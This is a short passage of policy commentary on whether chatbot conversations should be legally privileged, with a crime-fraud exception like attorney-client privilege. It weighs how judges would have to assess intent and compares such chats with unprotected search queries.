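Lawmakers could create a privilege for chatbot conversations with an exception for criminal plans, much as attorney-client privilege excludes conversations in which people seek a lawyer's help to commit a crime or fraud. A judge would then have to decide whether a conversation about poison concerned a real plan or the plot of a novel before prosecutors could use it. That would protect more innocent users, but the judge would have to answer the hardest question about intent before anyone had gathered the evidence needed to do so.

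If chatbot conversations were legally privileged, users who trusted the privilege would probably write more candidly. Their logs would then reveal more about what they intended, but fewer people could read them. If lawmakers gave no similar protection to search queries, a prosecutor might be able to obtain a suspect's three-word searches but not the conversation that explained them.
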